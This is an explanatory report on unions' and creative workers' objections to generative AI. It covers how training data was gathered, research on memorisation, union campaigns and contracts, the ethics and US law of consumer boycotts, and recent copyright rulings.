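# Labour objections to generative AI and the ethics of boycotting firms that use it

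## What the dispute is about and what a customer can refuse

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code. AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build it by training models on very large collections of existing examples, many of which people made for a living, such as novels, news reports, illustrations, songs and computer programs. Unions and creative workers object that the developers used this work without asking or paying for it, and that employers and customers now use the output in place of the people who did the work. Some customers have responded by refusing to buy from firms that use generative AI.

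Whether such a refusal makes sense depends on how the software works, who gets the money, and what the person refusing hopes to achieve.

### How works become a model

Developers begin by collecting material. They download web pages with automated tools, or take ready-made archives such as Common Crawl, a free store of more than 250 billion pages. Some have gone to shadow libraries, pirate sites that hold the full text of books. Others buy licences, meaning permission from a rights holder to use a work, usually for a fee, or draw on what their own users type and post. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, a pre-publication report of May 2025, lists these sources and warns that "publicly available", a phrase developers often use, does not mean authorised. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books, circulated online, and the books came from an unauthorised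 file-sharing source. (Even a final version of the report would not be binding law, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out in *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026), but its account of the technology does not depend on that.)

The developer then cleans the collection with automated filters. These remove duplicates and junk, and strip menus and "next" buttons from web pages, sometimes along with the name of the author or copyright owner. The works and records that remain are the training data, from which the developer computes the model's internal settings.

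Those settings are numbers, often billions of them, and they start out random. A large language model (LLM), the kind that handles text, trains by predicting the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word). The Copyright Office illustrates this with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that opens "There are few people in England". Given "There are few", the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow. The training program compares this prediction with Austen's actual word, "people", and adjusts the numbers so that "people" becomes slightly more likely next time. It repeats this for the rest of the sentence and for an enormous amount of other text. Many image models train differently. The developer adds random noise to captioned pictures and trains the model to predict the noise. The model can then start from pure noise and a caption and work back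 to a new picture.

A company may continue training a model that another company began. Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 models, for example, and Perplexity and Nvidia trained new models from them. The firm whose name is on a product may therefore not have collected any books itself.

### What the finished model holds

A model doesn't have room to store a full copy of its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. To measure how much a model can store, they trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so anything a model retained had to be memorised. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model could store about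 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one two-thousandth of the text. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in their experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, but even if the estimate is well off, the model would still be too small to hold all the text.

An average of that kind does not reassure the author of a particular book, because models memorise some books far more than others. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then repeated this every ten characters throughout the book. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability reached one in a thousand. This is a stricter test than it sounds, because a model has to give each of the 50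 correct tokens a probability of about 87 per cent on average. Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, however, had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, and the researchers extracted a near-perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel by entering only its first few words.

Those results fit neither side's description of an LLM. Authors who sue tend to call it a giant copying machine, and the companies answer that it contains only statistical correlations. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) offers more careful terms. Memorisation means that some text is stored in the model's parameters in some form. Extraction means that the model reproduces the text in its output. Market substitution is a separate question of whether a copy is close and complete enough that someone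 could use it instead of buying the original. Cooper wrote the note because prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite a paper that had counted five-word matches as memorisation, when researchers normally require about 37 words.

The labour complaint does not depend on the outcome of that argument. A developer copied the works when it collected them, whatever the model retained afterwards. Displacement, the loss of work or pay because customers or employers use AI output instead, does not require a stored copy either. A client can use an image generator instead of commissioning an illustrator even if the generator has memorised none of the illustrator's pictures.

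### Who stands between the worker and the customer

The dispute involves five parties: the worker who made something, the rights holder who owns it, the AI developer, the firm that uses someone else's model in its own business, and the customer.

The worker and the rights holder are sometimes the same person, as with a novelist who kept the copyright, but often they are not. In the United States an employer normally owns what its staff write, draw or program as part of the job. A newspaper can therefore license its archive without consulting the reporters, and it keeps the fee unless a contract provides otherwise. This makes "consent" and "pay" ambiguous, since either word can refer to the rights holder or the worker. A developer that answers the charge of theft by producing its licences may have satisfied every rights holder without satisfying any of the workers.

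Some people who work at firms that use AI don't want to use it themselves. Bekele (2025), in *Not everyone wants to use AI*, interviewed Noella Williams, a social media coordinator who objected to AI because of its environmental impact. Williams had to produce around 15 posts a day. Her employer did not strictly order her to write them with ChatGPT, but it encouraged her to, and she could not keep up otherwise.

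Four purchases show how much the customer's position along this chain can vary.

| Purchase | Who gets the customer's money | Where the AI comes in | Whose work it may displace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot subscription | The AI developer | It is the product | Anyone the subscriber might have hired: a translator, an editor, a programmer |
| A novel with an AI-generated cover | Publisher, bookshop, author | The cover only | A cover illustrator |
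| A game whose programmers used an LLM | The studio and the store | Code the player never sees | Programmers |
| An account at a bank whose help desk runs on an LLM | The bank, from fees and from lending out deposits | A service attached to the account | Call-centre staff |

The subscriber pays the developer directly. In the other three cases the customer pays a firm that uses AI, and only a small part of the price, if any, reaches the developer. Refusing the novel also hurts the novelist, who may have had no say over the cover and whose own earlier books may be in the training data. The player of the game may never learn that an LLM wrote any of it. The people who lose work at the bank may not be the people whose writing trained the model, and changing banks is inconvenient and may only lead the customer to another bank with the same kind of help desk.

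Some AI is even harder to refuse because it is built into another product. Google puts AI summaries on its search pages, and Microsoft has added its Copilot assistant to Word and Excel. Julie Carpenter, a specialist in how people deal with AI, described such integrations to Bekele as a form of "consent collapse". A customer can switch to another search engine or word processor, but must give up the whole product to avoid one part of it.

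### Boycott, abstention and buycott

People use "boycott" loosely for any refusal to buy. In the narrower sense, a boycott is a collective refusal meant to press a firm to meet a demand, and it succeeds if the firm meets the demand or at least moves towards it. Abstention is a personal refusal to buy, made to avoid taking part in a wrong, whether or not the refusal changes anything. One person can abstain successfully without publicity, provided there is a wrong and buying would involve the buyer in it. A buycott means deliberately buying from a firm to reward its conduct. It works only if the firm behaves better than its rivals in the relevant respect and gains enough custom to make that conduct profitable.

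Real campaigns mix these forms of refusal. Jeffrey Sardina's web page *Boycott AI* lists the consumer firms that Sardina considers the worst users of AI, including Disney, Coca-Cola and Hasbro. It also suggests alternatives to each, so it is in part a buycott list. Its reasoning is mostly that of a boycott. Sardina leaves out firms that fewer than one person in ten has heard of, because too few customers could act together against them, and would rather have 100 people boycott imperfectly than one do it perfectly. The list also omits Adobe because, although the firm remains keen on AI, it backed down from training on its users' data after a public backlash. These rules offer little to someone who abstains because they think buying from a firm is wrong, since the purchase would be no less wrong if the firm were obscure and would still be wrong if made only occasionally.

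The same distinction limits an objection from a fellow critic of AI. Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, shares the fear that AI will do terrible harm and calls the urge to boycott it laudable, but argues that nobody can boycott AI out of existence. Boycotts might help, on this view, but they "will not *work*". That may well be right about a boycott meant to abolish the technology. A boycott meant to get one publisher to hire illustrators again has a much smaller goal, and the case for abstaining does not depend on whether a boycott succeeds.

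### Labour grounds and other grounds

Customers refuse AI for many reasons, a good share of them unrelated to workers. There are two labour objections, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025), an encyclopedia chapter by a philosopher, covers both. The first is that creative and office workers may lose jobs, along with activities through which they express who they are. The second is that developers draw value from people who receive little or no compensation. Klenk adds that AI may also relieve people of work they find tedious.

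A firm can answer one of these complaints and leave another unanswered. Researchers at Cornell trained an image model, CommonCanvas, on about 70 million pictures that their makers had released under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse on stated terms. According to the Copyright Office, the researchers report performance comparable to Stable Diffusion 2's, with less than 3 per cent as much data. A publisher that used such a model for its covers would go a long way towards answering the complaint about consent, but the illustrator would still be out of a job.

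Other objections to AI concern different firms and call for different remedies. Williams objected to AI on environmental grounds but still used ChatGPT at work. Caswell (2026) reports in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that QuitGPT, a youth-led movement, urges people to delete the app because of OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions. Resist and Unsubscribe, a campaign against technology companies that it believes have too much sway over the US economy and president, recommends QuitGPT for openly political reasons. It accuses OpenAI of being Donald Trump's biggest technology donor.

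*The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) objects to the technology on safety grounds. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, published the essay on 9 September 2026, after an Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, publicly put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10 per cent and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marcus thinks extinction unlikely and worries more about lesser catastrophes, such as AI-generated pathogens or attacks on infrastructure. He argues that LLMs are unreliable, yet companies keep giving them more power to act. He wants developers to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that nobody can trust. He doubts that the US government will make them stop, so he leans towards a boycott "as a last but possibly necessary resort". He rejects a permanent ban and says the boycott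 can end if the leading developers reform.

Marcus's objection that generative AI is unreliable is separate from the objection that developers use people's work without paying for it. His objection would still stand if a developer paid every writer and illustrator whose work it had used. If someone built a perfectly reliable model from pirated novels, Marcus would have no further reason to refuse it, but the novelists would have as much reason as before. One person can hold both objections. In a later essay, *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) lists "IP theft on artists and writers" among the harms of generative AI, but notes that the wider effects on employment have so far been milder than some people expected.

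Critics of generative AI often bundle many objections together. *The case against generative AI* (Minimum Viable Blog, 2026) gives more than 50 reasons to reject the technology, under headings such as truth, the economy, and consent and human rights. It lists "AI is built on stolen labor" under consent and human rights, together with non-consensual pornography. A person abstaining from AI can accept the whole list, since any one sound reason is enough. The list is less useful for a boycott, because a firm couldn't tell from it which change would bring customers back.

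### The order of the questions

A customer deciding whether to join a boycott on labour grounds, or judging someone else's decision to join one, first needs to know what workers object to and whether they have asked customers to act. The customer also needs to know whose work developers used, what they paid for it, and what has happened to workers' earnings since. If the facts are roughly as the workers describe them, the next question is whether training on unpaid work wrongs them, which is a moral question that a court ruling on copyright does not settle. Even if such training wrongs workers, the customer did not train the model, so a further argument is needed to show that the customer is complicit, meaning partly to blame for a wrong someone else committed.

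The next step is to examine what one person's refusal can change, what earlier boycotts did to firms and to the workers they were supposed to help, and how customers have reacted so far to firms' use of AI. After that it makes sense to choose a target, a demand and a point at which to stop. Not everyone needs every step. Someone who only wants to abstain can skip the effects on firms, but can hardly skip the effects on workers. A boycott organiser has to consider all the effects but could leave open whether customers are complicit, since people may press a firm to treat workers better without believing its customers are to blame.

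## What unions object to and what they ask of customers

Unions make four main complaints about generative AI. They object that companies train models on people's work without paying them, that AI displaces workers, and that employers make staff use AI tools. Performers add that a studio can record a voice or face once and then use a digital copy without hiring the person again.

These complaints call for different remedies, often from different firms. A game studio can stop requiring its artists to use an image generator, but paying the illustrators whose pictures trained the generator is up to its developer. A voice actor may agree to a digital copy of their voice and be paid well for it, while another actor loses a part because the copy exists.

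### Which unions press which complaint

The Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance (MEAA), an Australian union of journalists, performers and other creative workers, objects mainly to companies training AI on creative work without paying for it. Its "Stop AI Theft" campaign includes an open letter to the heads of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X. According to Global Voices' *Australian creatives push back against AI theft* (2026), the signatories demand payment whenever these companies use their work, and compensation for work already taken.

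In December 2025, six game workers' unions in Europe issued a joint statement, the French union STJV's *One industry, one fight*, after a meeting in Paris. They objected that employers were forcing generative AI on workers, along with policies such as the return to the office, and making their working conditions worse. The statement does not mention training data.

SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, is most concerned about digital copies of performers. In a letter to its members, the union warned that some of the largest video game companies wanted to use performers' own performances to replace them. It demanded that performers keep the right to give or revoke consent, and that companies tell them about every such use and pay them for it.

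Many workers hold several of these complaints at once. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), which represents thousands of American game workers, surveyed 759 people in the industry in the United States and Canada between March and June 2026, with researchers from Cornell and Western universities. CWA's *Survey of Microsoft XBOX Video Game Workers on AI* (2026) covers the 364 who named their employer. More than 70 per cent of them were extremely concerned about AI "stealing intellectual property", and a similar share about its environmental impact. A smaller share, 40 per cent, were extremely concerned that AI would replace some or all of their own job, and another 20 per cent were moderately concerned.

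Those figures do not describe game workers in general. Most of the Microsoft respondents belonged to a union that was bargaining with the company over AI at the time, and people who feel strongly are more likely to answer such a survey. The Microsoft respondents all answered before the company announced 3,200 layoffs at Xbox, so their fears for their jobs may have grown since.

### The European game workers' manifesto

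On 16 November 2026 European game unions published a much longer document, IWGB Game Workers' *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry* (2026). Members of the game workers' branch of the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) wrote the manifesto with Game Workers Unite Ireland, the Spanish union CSVI and the FIOM-CGIL work council in Milan. Parker (2026), in *Video Game Union Manifesto Calls On Consumers*, credits six unions, adding the French and German ones. Those six met in Manchester on the day of publication, which may explain the difference.

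The manifesto covers the art, sound, code and dialogue that reach the player, as well as material that doesn't, such as early concept art and rough translations. It focuses on what happens to game workers and does not discuss the quality of AI output. It also mentions environmental harm and the exploitation of poorer countries as further reasons to resist generative AI.

The unions' first objection is that generative AI replaces workers, both directly and indirectly. They argue that employers use it mainly for tasks they would once have given to junior staff. Newcomers then can't find the jobs in which they would have learned the trade, and the industry later runs short of experienced people. According to the manifesto, some employers have made workers train the models that replaced them.

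The argument about compulsion is more original. Some studios order staff to use AI. Others make it optional but set deadlines that assume everyone uses it, which the unions say leaves staff no choice. Noella Williams, a social media coordinator, was in that position because she could not write 15 posts a day without ChatGPT. So a customer can't learn much from a firm's assurance that AI is optional for its staff without also knowing whether someone who declined to use it could keep up.

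The unions also say that artists and programmers who used to make things now supervise a generator and repair its output, and that they take less pride in the result and tire of the work. Employers may allow too little time to check the output properly and then blame workers for the errors. CWA's survey gives these complaints some support. Of the respondents who used generative AI, 59 per cent agreed that it created extra work correcting mistakes, and half said it made work more stressful. But they were evenly split on whether it made work faster or easier, so the experience is more mixed than the manifesto suggests.

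The unions claim in their manifesto that working with generative AI leads over time to "cognitive decline", which goes further than the research they cite. In that 2026 study, by Shaw and Nave, participants often adopted wrong answers from AI, especially under time pressure. This shows that people trust AI too readily, which is worrying in a job, but it doesn't show that their own abilities deteriorate.

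Training AI on creators' work without payment is a less prominent objection. Parker quotes the manifesto's reference to models "trained on stolen third-party data". *生成AI”関連の共同マニフェストを欧州のゲーム労組などが公開* (松本, 2026), a Japanese news report, notes that the manifesto also objects to the lack of payment for the original creators. The unions have added this complaint to the one they made a year earlier about working conditions.

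### Whether the manifesto calls for a boycott

The manifesto recommends that workers avoid generative AI as far as they can and that employers not force them to use it. It also recommends that players "be vocal about disliking genAI in games" and support "games made without genAI".

The unions are asking players for a buycott and public complaint, not a boycott. They use neither phrase to name a firm to avoid, ask players to refuse a purchase, or set a condition for buying again. A player could meet the request by buying one extra game made without AI and posting a complaint about another that used it.

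Supporting games made without AI could amount to boycotting the rest, since most players have a limited budget and a player who followed the advice every time would end up refusing every game made with AI. Still, the unions asked only for support, and they had a practical reason to stop there, whether or not it was their motive. The manifesto describes employers forcing AI on game workers, so at least some of the people it defends work on games that a strict boycott would hit.

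The advice to players is also in some tension with another principle Parker quotes from the manifesto, that workers should make the decisions about using generative AI. In November 2026 House House, the studio behind *Big Walk*, confirmed that an LLM had assisted with under 0.1 per cent of the game's code. If the programmers freely chose to use it, the studio met this principle, but the game would still not count as made without generative AI. Management at a large studio, meanwhile, might ban AI from a game without consulting anyone. Players who want to support workers' control therefore need to know who made the decision, which they can't learn from a "no AI" label.

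The Polish news report *Europejskie związki zawodowe opublikowały manifest przeciw AI* (Gulczyński, 2026) highlights the manifesto's closing argument that studios that come to depend on AI models are exposed, because the companies that own the models will eventually decide who can use them and at what price. The unions insist that none of this is inevitable and that players and developers can influence it. Players are only one of the manifesto's audiences, and *GenAI does not create, it appropriates* (Kerr, 2026) presents it mainly as a demand for regulation.

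### British and Australian campaigns

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, takes a friendlier view of the technology. Its *AI for Creative Workers* welcomes the economic and democratic benefits that AI may bring, including time savings, and calls for those gains to reach workers. The paper counts teachers and academics as creative workers, along with writers, artists and performers.

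The TUC wants an opt-in system for training, in which developers must get consent before using protected work commercially. It asks for consent from "the relevant creative workers and rights holders", so a licence from a publisher alone might not be enough. The TUC notes that creative workers routinely have to sign away all their rights to get a job, and then have no further say or pay. It also wants a right to have work removed from training datasets, new rights over a person's likeness, and freedom for workers to decide whether to use AI. The TUC does not ask customers to refuse anything in its 14 proposals, but it does ask for labels on AI output, which would help customers who want to refuse it.

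In Australia, MEAA's requests have varied somewhat over time. In July 2024 it told a Senate committee that people should be able to opt out of having their work used for training, the arrangement that the TUC considers unworkable. MEAA's *Big Tech agreement to ‘Stop Creative Theft’*, a later press release, calls for a levy on the large AI companies to pay for Australian creative and media work. It also asks for disclosure of training data, labels for consumers, laws against unauthorised digital replicas and legal protection for Indigenous culture. A levy can pay people for the use of their work without letting them refuse that use, so someone who objects mainly to the lack of consent might find an opt-in more important and a levy irrelevant.

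The campaign's requests to the public are modest. MEAA's *Stop AI Theft* page asks supporters to put up a poster at work, share it on social media and tell others about the campaign. The campaign's main success came in October 2025, when the Australian government ruled out a copyright exception that would have let developers train AI on Australian work without permission.

| Organisation | Main complaints | What it wants from firms or government | What it asks of the public |
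|---|---|---|---|
| IWGB Game Workers and partners | Displacement, forced use, unpaid training | No forced use; workers decide | Support games made without generative AI; complain publicly |
| TUC | Unpaid training, loss of control over work and likeness | Opt-in, payment, likeness rights | No request among its 14 proposals |
| MEAA | Unpaid training, displacement, digital copies | Payment, disclosure, laws on replicas | Share posters and the campaign page |
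| CWA | Forced use, displacement, unpaid training | A say over AI in union contracts | No request in its survey report |

### What strikes and contracts secured

The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that limited how studios could use AI. A studio could not treat AI text as the work of a writer or use it to reduce a human writer's credit. It could not require a writer to use AI, and it had to tell writers when material it gave them was AI-generated. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed. The contract did not settle payment for AI training, but the guild reserved the right to argue that training on its members' scripts was unlawful.

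SAG-AFTRA's strike against the same studios lasted 118 days. The union's 2023 contract distinguished digital replicas made with the performer's participation from those assembled out of existing material. Studios needed consent for both, with some exceptions, and had to describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms. If a studio used a replica in the production for which it had hired the performer, it had to pay for the days the performer would otherwise have worked. The contract did not ban wholly synthetic performers, which resemble no particular actor, but it required studios to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

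The two contracts therefore gave the most protection against forced use and digital copies, some against displacement, and little against unpaid training. This is partly because the studios were mainly buyers of AI, and the companies that had trained the best-known models were not part of the negotiations. The contracts ran until May and June 2026, so their terms show what the strikes won but may no longer be in force.

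Video game performers had to strike separately, beginning in July 2024. In its talking points, their union, SAG-AFTRA (2024), called withholding labour their "single greatest point of leverage". It still allowed members to work on any game whose producer had signed one of its interim agreements, and asked supporters to spread the word that they wanted human storytelling. The contract that ended the dispute in July 2025 required game companies to obtain consent for digital replicas and disclose how they used them. It also let performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike, a protection the 2023 film contract lacked. Without it, an employer could have kept using a replica of a striking actor's voice to make new material.

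### Where labour disagrees

Some unions want to bargain over how employers use AI, and others want employers to use it as little as possible. SAG-AFTRA told its game performers that technological change is inevitable and that performers adapt to it. The European game unions deny that generative AI is inevitable and advise their members to avoid it. CWA's position is closer to SAG-AFTRA's. It writes that game workers are "not opposed to machine learning tools" that help them make good games, and it wants contract language giving them a say in which uses are appropriate.

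CWA has some evidence for its approach. In its survey, workers with more influence over how they used AI also reported better experiences with it. Only 27 per cent of the Microsoft respondents reported high influence, compared with 42 per cent of those at other studios. CWA acknowledges that a survey taken at one time can't show cause and effect. People who like AI may simply get more say over it, or good employers may offer both influence and better tools.

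The European unions, like CWA, want workers to decide when to use AI, so the two camps are closer than their language suggests. They differ over what workers should do with that power, which matters to customers. If Microsoft signed the contract CWA wants, CWA members might be content to use AI in an Xbox game, but a player following the European manifesto would still have reason to choose a different game.

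A second disagreement, over who may strike a deal on AI training, became public in Australia in August 2025. On 7 August the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national federation, joined media companies in opposing a copyright exemption for AI firms, in a statement titled *Unions and media bosses align on protecting creative workers and their industries* (2025). Two weeks later its secretary, Sally McManus, announced a "breakthrough" with the Tech Council, which represents technology companies. She said the two sides had agreed to try to devise a model under which people would be "actually paid for what they produce", as AAP's *Arts sector poised to benefit from AI content deal* reported.

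The reaction was largely hostile. The Guardian's *ACTU claims of agreement with tech firms over training AI* (2025) quotes the head of the Australian Recording Industry Association, who asked how anyone could reach an agreement without involving copyright holders. The Australian Society of Authors and the Copyright Agency, which collects licence fees, insisted on licensed access. A News Corp spokesperson told Capital Brief's *News Corp discredits AI payment talks* that the Copyright Act already ensured payment and needed no change. Even the Tech Council's chief executive said that nobody had yet determined or agreed on a solution. McManus called the talks a first step.

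MEAA, the union with the most creative workers at stake, welcomed the talks as a "long-overdue breakthrough", so the criticism was not simply creative workers rejecting a deal made without them. Many of the critics represented rights holders, such as record labels and a newspaper publisher, which stood to lose control of a payment system if unions negotiated it. Employees who had signed their rights away had more to gain from a new payment scheme than from stricter enforcement of copyright law, under which their employers are paid. The Society of Authors is harder to place, because writers are workers who often own their copyrights.

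### What US law lets unions ask of the public

American law restricts unions' calls for boycotts, but less than people often think. A union in a dispute with a game studio may ask the public not to buy that studio's games. The restrictions apply to secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one business to stop dealing with another. Section 8(b)(4) of the National Labor Relations Act forbids a union to "threaten, coerce, or restrain" a business for that purpose.

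Picketing outside a shop can count as coercion, depending on what the pickets ask shoppers to do. In 1964 the Supreme Court allowed a union to picket Safeway supermarkets because it asked shoppers only to avoid apples from the growers it was in dispute with. In 1980 the Court ruled against pickets at firms that sold almost nothing except one insurer's policies, which customers could not have refused without abandoning the firms. A bank whose help desk runs on an LLM resembles the 1980 case, because its customers can't avoid the model without closing their accounts. A union in a dispute with the model's developer would be taking a legal risk if it picketed the bank.

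The Supreme Court treated leaflets differently in *DeBartolo v. Florida Gulf Coast Building Trades Council* (1988). A construction union objected to the wages paid by a contractor that was building a department store in a Tampa shopping mall. It handed out leaflets asking people not to shop anywhere in the mall until the mall's owner promised that all its contractors would pay fair wages. The Court held that the leaflets were lawful, even though most of the shops had nothing to do with the contractor. The union had not picketed or been violent, and the Court reasoned that persuading customers is not the same as coercing a business. It also found that reading the act as a ban on leaflets would raise serious doubts about free speech.

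By the same reasoning, a union in dispute with an AI developer could peacefully give the bank's customers truthful leaflets asking them to take their money elsewhere, but it could not use those leaflets to get the bank's staff to strike.

Workers who speak to the public on their own risk losing work. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had distributed leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning that they were in a labour dispute with it. Game testers who told the public that their studio's AI art was poor, but didn't mention their working conditions, might be as poorly protected. The act doesn't cover independent contractors, so a freelance illustrator who calls for a boycott has no protection under it if the client stops sending work.

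None of this explains the wording of the European manifesto, whose writers work under other countries' laws, or prevents CWA from asking players to refuse Xbox games. CWA's report instead calls on Microsoft to negotiate, and the most likely explanation is that the union thinks bargaining will serve its members better than a boycott at this stage.

### How to check for a request, and what it should count for

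Customers can usually find out in an afternoon whether the workers at a firm have asked for a boycott. The union's website is the best place to start, since press reports can be wrong even about how many unions are behind a document. In the United States, the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, publishes a list of the boycotts it endorses. A real boycott call should specify the firm, what customers should refuse, and what the firm must do to end the boycott. It should also be dated, because a union may forget to take down an old appeal after signing a contract. If the union asks people only to share a poster or to support other products, it has not called for a boycott.

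It also matters which workers are asking. A union at a game studio can speak for the programmers there, but it has no mandate from the novelists whose books trained the studio's LLM. An authors' society may have good reason to call for a boycott of that LLM while knowing nothing about the programmers. Where there is no union, a public letter from the staff is weaker evidence, and it helps to know how many signed it and whether others disagreed.

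A request from the affected workers deserves weight because they usually know better than customers whether lower sales would make management negotiate or lead to more layoffs. They would also suffer much of the harm if the boycott went wrong, which gives them a claim to decide whether to take the risk. A customer who rejects their request needs a better reason than a general feeling that boycotts don't work.

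But a demand can be unjust even when a union asks customers to support it. A union answers to its members, and what it asks for may be bad for people outside it, such as freelancers who use AI to compete with larger firms. Union leaders can also misjudge the effects of a boycott. The case for deferring to them is strongest on tactics within their own workplace and much weaker on whether training on published work is theft, since a programmer has no special authority on that question.

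Silence from workers is harder to interpret. Many of the people whose work trained the models have no union, and some of those in unions fear for their jobs, so customers can learn little from this silence about whether these people feel wronged. It means more when a union is already campaigning publicly and has chosen another method. Anyone who organised a boycott of Xbox games on behalf of CWA's members while CWA was asking for a contract would be replacing the workers' plan with their own. If the workers asked customers to keep buying, an organiser would have to stop claiming to act for them and show that the boycott served someone else with a serious complaint, such as the outside artists.

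Abstention depends much less on what anyone has asked for. A person who thinks buying a product would make them complicit in a wrong has the same reason to refuse it whether or not a union has asked them to. But refusing out of solidarity with workers involves taking some notice of what they want.

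## What work was used, what was paid and what happened to earnings

The factual part of the complaint is largely right. AI developers trained their models on enormous amounts of writing, art, music and code without asking the people who made it, and at least two developers, Anthropic and Meta, downloaded books from pirate sites. The companies seldom deny this, but they argue that the law allows training on such work, and courts have partly agreed. The evidence that workers' earnings have fallen is weaker, though it points to losses for some freelancers.

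### What each developer used

The record is most complete for Anthropic, because authors sued the company and a judge ruled on the evidence. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded the pirated Books3 collection, then at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen) and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. In a separate case about song lyrics, Anthropic acknowledges training its Claude models on the lyrics and much other copyrighted material, according to *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), PayAuthors' summary of the company's filing.

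Meta also used shadow libraries. When the novelist Richard Kadrey and twelve other authors sued, Judge Vince Chhabria found that the company had downloaded their books from these sites to train its Llama models. Meta has also trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and in 2024 it licensed news from Reuters, as The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh ‘Fair Use’* notes.

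OpenAI has disclosed less. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, its 2020 paper on GPT-3, lists filtered web pages, Wikipedia and two collections called Books1 and Books2, but does not identify where the books came from. Sag (2026), a law professor, argues that OpenAI's training was fair, but his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* devotes a heading to the company's "acquisition of training material from unsavory sources". OpenAI also has licences with news publishers, and it trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out.

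Google's training data is the least well documented of the four. In 2025, during the US government's antitrust case over search, a Google executive testified that the setting publishers used to opt out of AI training did not cover the AI features in search. At that time, a publisher could keep its articles out of those features only by leaving Google's search results.

These records establish that the companies copied people's work, but they rarely show which works the companies used in which products. Developers change their training data from one model to the next, so a company that had a book on its servers in 2021 may not have used it to train a model it sold in 2026.

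### What American courts have decided

American law allows some copying without permission, which is called fair use. Judges weigh four factors, and the AI cases have depended mainly on two of them. One is whether the copying serves a new purpose, which lawyers call a transformative use. The other is whether it harms the market for the original.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books and scanning books the company had bought were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Chhabria reluctantly ruled for Meta. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he found the company's use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had produced no evidence of it. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, reads the decision as holding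 that such training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because the authors were poorly represented. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors asked for permission to appeal. By the end of July 2026, Contreras had recorded no early appeal of the fair-use ruling but did list a scheduled trial on other issues.

The two judges disagreed about displacement, which matters more to unions than most points of copyright law. Chhabria thought that a model able to produce endless competing books could harm authors' sales without copying any of their sentences, and that this would often defeat a claim of fair use. Alsup rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. If other judges follow Chhabria, authors can use copyright law against at least some displacement, but if they follow Alsup, authors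 will have to rely on contracts and legislation instead.

The first American appeal court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search tool using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for its Westlaw service. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that the use was not fair, since ROSS hoped to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for much the same purpose. Authors Alliance, which represents authors who favour fair use, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the rule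 that copyright doesn't protect an idea that can be put in only a few ways.

ROSS's tool found passages in judges' opinions and did not write new text, so the ruling may not apply to a chatbot. The ruling probably helps an illustrator whose pictures were used to train an image generator sold to publishers more than it helps a novelist whose books were used to train a bank's help-desk chatbot.

Programmers have had less success. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers California, upheld the dismissal of claims that an AI coding model had removed copyright information from their code, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). Those claims concerned the missing information, so the court did not decide whether training on code is fair use. Anthropic cited the decision in the lyrics case. PayAuthors'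 *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) describes a claim over 499 songs in that case.

In the largest case, which is still open, the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others are suing OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial. He accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guilds among those supporting the plaintiffs, and Authors Alliance and the American Library Association among those supporting the defendants. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US Justice Department has also sided with the defendants.

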